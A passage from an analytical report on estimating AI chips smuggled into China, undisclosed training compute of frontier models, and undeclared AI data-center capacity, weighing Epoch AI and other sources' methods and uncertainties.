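The tax and fraud figures show that undetected activity can be several times larger than detected activity, but they give no reason to prefer a 25% detection rate for chips over 15% or 40%. A 15% rate would put the total at about 1,020,000, and a 40% rate would put it at about 383,000.

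### Vendors and volumes

The resale-side estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't require a detection rate. Epoch took this approach from CNAS (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Reporters provided most of the evidence. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The next month, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch's 90% interval is 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, and a wider 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports included a number. Following CNAS, Epoch generally assumes that a vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year (a 95% interval).

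For 2024, the geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. But a few very large sellers raise the average per vendor well above the midpoint. If sales volumes follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about 2,700 chips a year, and 75 vendors would sell about 200,000.

The better estimate depends on whether vendors' volumes are independent. If they are, large and small sellers balance out, and 75 vendors would sell about 200,000 chips with a standard deviation of only 16%. If every vendor sells the same unknown amount, the median total is 118,000, and the 90% interval extends by a factor of 5.5 in each direction. Epoch chose a model between these extremes, in which vendors share the market's good and bad years but also vary individually. This seems sensible, but no sales records are available to show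 how much vendors' volumes vary together.

Epoch also raised the ceiling on vendors' volumes for April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in that period, almost $400 million of it through one seller, Gate of the Era. Finally, Epoch assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market (with a 90% interval of 57 to 96%) and divided its market total by that share, which adds 22% at the median.

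The evidence from vendors has its own biases. Resellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock to possible customers, and a chip that one vendor sells to another can be counted twice. Large buyers that organize their own smuggling have no reason to disclose it. Nvidia, which was lobbying to sell more chips to China, had an interest in a low estimate. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recalls that Nvidia's chief executive spent years insisting there was no evidence of smuggling.

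### What averaging does to the interval

The resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged random draws from this estimate and the diversion-based one, with more weight on diversion.

| | Median | 90% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 8.9 |
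| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 10 |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 |

The combined interval's lower bound is above those of the other two intervals. If the draws are independent, a low draw on one side usually comes with a higher one on the other, so the average is rarely very low. Taking a 60:40 weighted average of draws from two independent lognormal distributions with the published medians and intervals gives a median of about 660,000 and a 90% interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million. This is so close to the published result that Epoch probably treated the two sides as independent.

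If the errors on the two sides were perfectly correlated, the same blend would have a median of about 600,000 and an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly correlated. Epoch notes that averaging narrows the interval and raises the median.

Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale table, but they account for only about 9,000 H100e. The overlap between the largest items may be much bigger. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers in its report on the 2025 market, and Epoch cannot tell how many of them came from the scheme in the indictment. The same chips can count toward both the diversion and resale estimates, since both are supposed to measure the same flow, but a mistake about those chips, such as counting servers that never reached China, could affect both.

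Averaging also lets Epoch be more confident about the minimum. Epoch considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. If both estimates are roughly lognormal, the diversion estimate alone gives about a 20% chance that the total is below 300,000, and the resale estimate alone gives about 11%. In the combined distribution, the chance falls to around 6%.

### Estimates that feed into each other

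CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. His total is not independent support for a figure in the hundreds of thousands, because he took the 140,000 for 2024 directly from CNAS, treating each chip as one H100 equivalent, and added 312,000 for 2025 from a simulation similar to the one CNAS had used.

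The resale side of Epoch's estimate uses the same CNAS ranges for vendors and volumes. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The estimates also depend on the same news. Zakaria's simulation gave a median of 240,000 for 2025 before the Supermicro case became public and 312,000 afterwards, and that case makes up half of the allegations in Epoch's table.

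The three estimates assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch assumed that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with more of the older and much weaker A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumed more of the new B200s and B300s than Zakaria did. As a result, the cumulative medians are closer in number of chips than in H100e. Epoch's median is 466,000 chips, and adding CNAS's 2024 figure to ChinaTalk's 2025 figure gives 378,000.

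### Working backwards from China's total compute

An analyst with a reliable figure for all the AI computing power available to China could subtract everything that arrived legally to estimate the amount smuggled. Zakaria's article and a companion piece by Nick Corvino estimated the total computing power in two different ways.

Zakaria estimated the supply by adding the 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips to about 460,000 from legal purchases abroad, 904,000 made by Chinese companies and 1,026,000 in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

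Corvino estimated demand, and ChinaTalk published his calculation the day after Zakaria's article. He arrived at 2.8 million H100e and cited the supply count as about 2.7 million. The two did not share their numbers until both had finished. Corvino estimated that serving users in China keeps 237,000 H100e running at any moment. Deployed chips are idle part of the time, so he divided by 0.55 to get 431,000. He then added 128,000 for training AI models to get about 558,000, and divided that by 0.20, his guess at the share of all China's chips in use at any given moment.

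The agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Corvino's method gives 5.6 million if the share in use is 10% and 1.9 million if it is 30%. His last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 20% refers to chips in operation, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones. About 280,000 are in operation on average (the 237,000 plus the training chips for four months of the year), and dividing that by 0.20 gives 1.4 million. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

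Demand for computing is almost no help in estimating how many chips smugglers brought in, because the result varies so much with the total used. Zakaria's three other categories add up to 2.39 million H100e. Subtracting them from Corvino's total of 2.8 million leaves about 410,000 for smuggling, which is close to 452,000, but subtracting them from his other two totals leaves 3.2 million or minus 490,000.

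According to a reader's comment under Zakaria's article, a Chinese official said in a speech that China's AI computing capacity was 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That would be about 800,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations. Zakaria's count, excluding chips in other countries, is about 1.8 million. Even if we knew which operations the figure refers to, it would be unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips.

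### Customs records that disagree

Trade statistics provide evidence that does not depend on a detection rate or a guess about vendors. When one country exports goods to another, both usually record the shipment. A smuggler may hide a chip shipment from the exporting country, where it could attract attention, and still declare it in China, where selling chips restricted by US export controls is legal.

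Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch's April report, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent between 130,000 and 210,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch's table, roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e.

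Recent seizures show how such a gap can arise. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport intercepted 30 AI servers that a syndicate had declared as electric components. The officers had seized another 72 in June.

But trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures, and the value of an import usually includes freight and insurance. Those costs could not explain imports more than six times the recorded exports, but transit trade might explain much of the gap.

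False descriptions can also hide shipments in the Chinese records. International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* describes an $11 million shipment containing restricted Nvidia servers, sent from Malaysia to a Chinese company. The records listed it as "storage chassis".

The research group C4ADS (2026) searched trade records and identified 50 chip shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1/200 of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

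The $3.2 billion of unexplained trade on the Malaysian route supports the view that smuggling is worth billions of dollars, but it does not show what share of smuggling is detected. The twelve alleged cases are worth almost $5 billion, and some of those chips may also be part of the Malaysian gap. At Supermicro's price per H100e, a total of 660,000 H100e would cost about $12 billion. The Malaysian gap is compatible with that total, but also with a much smaller one.

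### Cases and estimates since April

In late September 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on October 1. The alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, mostly or entirely within the period that Epoch studied, but Lui's name is not in Epoch's table.

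The indictment does not give a total number of chips, but the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. These servers usually hold eight chips each, which makes roughly 8,500 H100s, or 3% of the alleged smuggling Epoch had counted. Some of the chips were A100s, so the true number of H100e could differ.

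More cases should turn up at any detection rate below 100%, so one new case is weak evidence about the rate, but a series of them would be informative. If 80% of smuggled compute had already come to light by April, Epoch's 153,000 H100e would leave about 38,000 undiscovered, and Lui's servers could be a fifth of that. At 25%, about 459,000 would remain. If cases from 2024 and 2025 that surface later add up to much more than 38,000 H100e, the 80% rate was too high.

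According to Epoch AI's changelog, Epoch added its smuggling estimate to its chip ownership data at the end of April. In late November, its *Geopolitics of AI* page showed no revision of the April report. Nevertheless, in the TechCrunch article *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz credits Epoch with an estimate of about two million chips for 2024 and 2025. That is more than four times the 466,000 chips in the report, and Fernholz does not explain the difference.

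SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gave a much higher estimate in November 2026, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware converted this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the power rating of a single chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, which draw nearly twice as much power as their AI chips alone, the number of chips would be only slightly more than half as large. Even then, the chips would be equivalent to between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100s. Some of them may have arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch's estimate covers. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed its chip counts, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

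In November 2026, Bloomberg found a serial number in Chinese loan filings for a rack of 72 restricted chips at a Shanghai data center, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack was discovered only because its owner had used it as collateral. A public warranty database showed that Taiwan's Gigabyte had made the rack, and Gigabyte then traced it to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

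One serial number cannot reveal a total, but a few hundred could be used to estimate the detection rate, which Epoch had to borrow from studies of tax and fraud. Investigators could compare serial numbers from Chinese filings with those in earlier criminal cases. The share of serial numbers in the filings that also appeared in the cases would be a direct estimate of the detection rate, as with the overlapping lists of war deaths. The estimate would be fair only if owners who borrow against their servers are as likely as others to have bought from smugglers who get caught.

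## Training compute that AI developers do not publish

Counting a developer's chips shows how much computing power it could use, but not how much it used to train any one model. A model's *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Developers can work this out from their own records, but few publish it. Outsiders have to estimate it from chips, the model's design or its performance.

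### What developers withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to between 40 and 41, but the two scores are not directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same and several of the others became stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

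The average score on the nine questions about compute was 26%. IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, scored 100%, while the other eleven companies averaged 12%. Only these two published the compute used in their final training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all nine questions. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least. An average of the published figures would therefore be far below the true average for all models, as in the example of the hundred factories, whose owner guarded the large ones better. IBM says that the final pre-training run for its 8-billion-parameter model cost about $2 million, which is tiny by the standards of the largest developers.

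Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of models without a compute figure. The closest count is in ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, which reports that 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 came without training code. A developer can withhold its code and still publish its compute, so the two counts could differ.

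### Counting from chips or from the design

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the organization fills in missing figures. One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An Nvidia H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. If a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the training compute is

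10⁵ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 × 10⁶ × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Setting utilization to 100% gives 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip cannot exceed its peak speed, so this is an upper bound if the developer used at most 100,000 chips for at most 90 days and trained in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit could reach 1.5 × 10²⁷.

Raising the assumed utilization from 30% to 50% increases the estimate only from 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders are usually much less sure about the number of chips and the length of the run than about utilization. For GPT-4, Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports of both, and estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

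Utilization is also becoming harder to guess. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating text uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 5 to 20% utilization for this kind of training. At 10%, the same 100,000 chips would perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a quarter of the first estimate.

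The second method starts from the model's design:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each parameter, processing one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

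Epoch prefers this method when it has the details, because it requires no guess about utilization. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use just some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, an analyst who counts all of them will overestimate its compute by a factor of 20.

Epoch grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative. The 90% interval extends in each direction by a factor of 3 for confident estimates, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has a 90% interval of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

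### Reading compute off test scores

When a developer discloses neither the hardware nor the design of a model, Epoch can still estimate its training compute from its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Models with more training compute generally score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks.

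Suppose that open models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 50% on a test and those trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 73%. On a standard logistic curve through those points, a score of 82% corresponds to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is very sensitive to the score near the top of the curve. An increase from 95% to 96% raises the estimate by 70%, from 8.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while a one-point increase in the middle of the curve raises it by about 10%.

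With data from January 2025, Epoch AI used this method to estimate the training compute of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test the method's accuracy, Epoch AI left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated that model's compute from the rest.

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
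| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Over all the tests, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

These tests show how well some open models predict others. Applying the result to GPT-4o also requires assuming that OpenAI gets about as much performance from a given amount of compute as Meta or Alibaba does, which the open models cannot test. This is another version of the assumption that Wu called the most crucial, that units which look alike do not differ in ways connected with being observed.

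If OpenAI needed only a third as much compute as the open developers to reach the same scores, Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o should be 1.3 × 10²⁵. If it needed a fifth, the estimate should be 7.6 × 10²⁴. Such differences do occur. DeepSeek-v2 scored as well as a typical model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. Epoch thinks the undisclosed models were probably more efficient than the Llama 3 series, so it fits its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. This lowers its estimates, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it lowers them enough.

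We can roughly check Epoch AI's benchmark estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against the model's training cost, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put at "a few $10M's." At $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch treats as typical, and 40% utilization, $20 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million would buy 3.6 × 10²⁵. The benchmark estimate is therefore possible but at the high end, as we would expect if Anthropic was more efficient than the open developers.

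The estimate for GPT-4.5 may instead be too low. Its test scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch later used a rough figure of $200 million for the cost of its pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. By the same conversion, $200 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice as much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a similar mismatch for Grok 4, which xAI pre-trained on more data than any earlier model without making it markedly better than smaller rivals.

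### When a trend breaks

An analyst could also extend a trend instead of examining the individual model. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. Multiplying Epoch's figure for GPT-4 by 100 gives 2.1 × 10²⁷ for GPT-5. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year, and extending that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's in August 2025 gives about 1.0 × 10²⁷.

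Both forecasts were probably far too high. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. If GPT-4.5 used about 1.4 × 10²⁶, the first forecast was at least 15 times too high and the second at least 7 times.

The explanation is post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior. Until around September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch roughly calculates that a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending by a factor of ten, for example from $200 million to $20 million, and still get the same performance.

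That does not explain why OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, because competitors were gaining on it and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed either model's compute, so Epoch's conclusion is also an estimate.

The benchmark method also fails when a model scores better with less compute. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so curves fitted to older models would have put its compute above GPT-4.5's instead of below it. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, for reasons like this. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models but gives no compute figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

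Epoch AI expected the old trend to return with GPT-6, because the savings from post-training could not continue for long. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and further growth would add heavily to the total.

It is also unclear what the total should include. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the large model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller one's. If experiments count, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

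### From a whole chip fleet to one model

A developer cannot train a model on more chips than it has, so the size of its fleet can provide an upper bound on its training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for the later figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

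OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Running all 386,000 H100-equivalents in the estimated fleet at full 16-bit speed for 90 days would give an upper bound of 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, between 20 and 50 times the two figures for GPT-4.5's training compute. A 180-day run would double that bound, and any error in the fleet estimate would carry over to it.

An analyst can get closer to a plausible figure by assuming more about how a developer uses its chips. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

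| Assumption added | OpenAI's compute in 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All chips at full speed all year | 2.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 40% utilization | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Half of it for research and training | 5.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 10% of that for final training runs | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |

The first row is an upper bound if the fleet estimate is right. The last row is a fiftieth of the first, but it is only an estimate and covers all the models OpenAI trained for release that year. Epoch reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The 10% is rounded from Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

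Using that share to estimate OpenAI's training compute is partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated the share from its own estimates of the models' compute. Those estimates had wide ranges, from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o and from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for the video model Sora Turbo.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide better evidence. They disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and they had published most of their models. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the share to about 12%. If 22.6% were the right share for OpenAI, the value in the last row of the table would rise to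 1.3 × 10²⁷.

These shares also measure spending, not operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The fleet estimate starts from OpenAI's published capacity, measured in electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. No other leading developer has published its capacity over time. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million of them. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it instead matches each year's added power to the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. This gives a higher estimate of computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt.

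OpenAI had a reason to publish this number. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI sent investors a memo comparing its 1.9 gigawatts with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, while both companies were preparing to go public. The figure may well be accurate, but OpenAI would have been less likely to send such a memo if it had less capacity than Anthropic.

### No public estimates for the newest models

Epoch AI still publishes estimates of chip shipments, data centers and spending, but it has been slower to put compute figures on individual models. Its *Publications* page listed ten new items between October 30 and November 18, 2026, including tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on real work tasks and an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. None is an estimate of training compute for a model released in 2026, so it seems that no one has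 publicly tested the forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

No developer also seems to have published the exact compute of a model after outsiders estimated it. Amodei's remark about cost comes closest, but the highest cost that fits it is at least twice the lowest. The wartime analysts could eventually compare their tank estimates with German records. Stock market listings may allow a similar check for AI, and Denain and Wu hope for more data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. But the listing documents from MiniMax and Z.ai gave total research spending rather than compute per model.

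### Whether silence is informative

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how a company's silence can reveal what it is trying to hide. For example, ten developers might have used 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of training compute, with investors valuing each developer by the compute they think it used. If all ten stay silent, investors assume the average, 5.5. The developers that used 6 or more units would be valued more highly if they published, so they publish.

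Investors now know that a silent developer has between 1 and 5 units, and they assume the average, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 therefore publish. The average for the remaining developers falls to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2. Only the developer with 1 unit has nothing to gain from publishing, and investors can infer its total from its silence.

The argument depends on several premises, and they fit training compute unevenly.

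Developers must know their own figures, and investors must know that they do. This is a reasonable assumption about a company that pays for every hour of chip time.

A published figure must be true or at least checkable. Investors can sue over false statements in a share prospectus, but they cannot check a compute figure in a blog post.

Publishing training compute probably puts a developer at a disadvantage. Rivals can learn from a compute figure how the developer got its results and how much it would cost to match them. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that invest heavily in compute may see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep it secret.

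Investors can infer from a developer's silence that its compute figure is low only if all developers want to look large and investors know this. But a company may want to impress investors with a high figure while persuading regulators that its model is too small to need special rules. Another may want to be known for getting good results with little compute. In such cases, investors can't tell from silence whether the hidden figure is high or low.

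Finally, investors must treat silence as bad news, which they may not do if they can judge a developer by its revenue or by how well its models work.

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye modeled disclosure when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 50% chance of being unable to publish, whatever its figure. Those with 5 or more units publish if they can, while those with 4 or less stay silent. The average for silent developers is then 4.6, not much below the 5.5 that investors assumed at the start. If that chance is only 10%, the average falls to 2.9.

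Companies that declined to take part in the transparency index gave Wan and colleagues several reasons. One said its team was too busy, another said this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said it does not consider itself an AI developer. These may be excuses, but an outsider cannot rule out that some are true, which is all Dye's result requires.

IBM and Writer publish their training compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. This is also the reverse of what Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts. If publishing had no downside and every developer wanted to look large, the companies with the most compute would publish first. An analyst who treated not publishing as a sign of low compute would therefore get the order of these companies badly wrong.

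### Reporting thresholds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that they will. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, so its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

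Such a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just under it. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid the extra duties by cutting its training run by a tenth. It could also try to move work into activities it does not count as training, such as generating synthetic text. The Act's preamble addresses this by counting the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning toward the total. An official figure may therefore be higher than an outsider's estimate of the same model's final training run, even if both are correct.

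Outsiders would have trouble detecting such behavior. Epoch AI gives figures for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and 12 of those figures are at most 2.2 × 10²⁵. An average-sized error in the benchmark method could put any of these 12 models on the wrong side of the threshold, although Epoch had better evidence than test scores for several of them. Epoch also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

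Compute estimates can depend heavily on judgment, as Epoch's estimate for Inflection-2.5 did. The developer said that the model used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is right. But Inflection-2.5 performed better than its predecessor, which the company had said used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch assumed that the newer model had used at least as much and listed it at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly the threshold.

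The largest developers can no longer plausibly stay under 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about four hours at 40% utilization. The incentive matters more for smaller companies, and for large ones where the law sets a higher threshold, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP in California's 2025 frontier AI law. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. It warns that its counts will miss more of the models above a threshold as the largest models move further beyond it, because smaller models are less likely to be publicly documented.

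European regulators can learn much more than the public. Developers of models above the threshold must document the training compute, in FLOP, and the training time, and give these figures to the Commission's AI Office on request. They face fines for supplying false information. But the Act also protects trade secrets, so the public may see only the Commission's list of models that pose systemic risk. A model's presence on that list suggests that it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP but does not prove it, because the Commission can also designate smaller models. The regulators' files could show how accurate Epoch's estimates are, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the comparison.

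## AI data centers outside any declaration

European regulators can ask a developer how much compute it used, but they depend on the developer to include every data center involved. An international agreement to limit AI training would have the same weakness. Governments would declare their data centers and admit inspectors, who would need some assurance that no large data center was missing from the list.

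No agreement to declare AI data centers is in force, so there is no list to check. Researchers have instead tried to estimate the maximum computing power that could be hidden. They estimate how many AI chips the world has bought and subtract those with a known owner, which leaves a *residual*.

### Subtracting the known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a hidden cluster of AI chips could be, as part of a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI. Using data from Epoch AI, they put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips and say the owning company is known for 15.7 million of them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to everyone else. They expect that more work would trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as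 an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Although the figures are given as numbers of chips, they must be in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. The unit matters to anyone looking for the missing hardware, because a million H100e could be a million H100s or only 400,000 of the newer B200s.

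Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the total. Most of Google's share is its own chips, called TPUs.

Epoch AI estimated these owners' holdings rather than tracing them directly. Its *Methodology* for the ownership data explains that Epoch divides Nvidia's sales among the large customers using Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For 2025, for example, Epoch raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure didn't fit Meta's growing spending. For every 10 million H100e that Nvidia sells, an adjustment of that size moves 200,000 to Meta from "Other", the category for whatever remains after all the adjustments.

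Most of the chips in "Other" probably belong to the kinds of owners listed in Epoch AI's *FAQ*: smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data center capacity, enough for about 600,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Smuggled chips could account for several hundred thousand more.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million is an estimate based on judgment, because they did not calculate how much of the 4.5 million further work would trace. The subtraction supports only the 4.5 million, which is an upper bound only if the total is not too low and the traced part is not too high.

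The logic also has a gap, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A government or company with millions of known chips could put some of them in an undeclared data center. The residual limits what an unknown owner could have, but known owners would matter at least as much to an agreement on AI.

### A small difference between two large numbers

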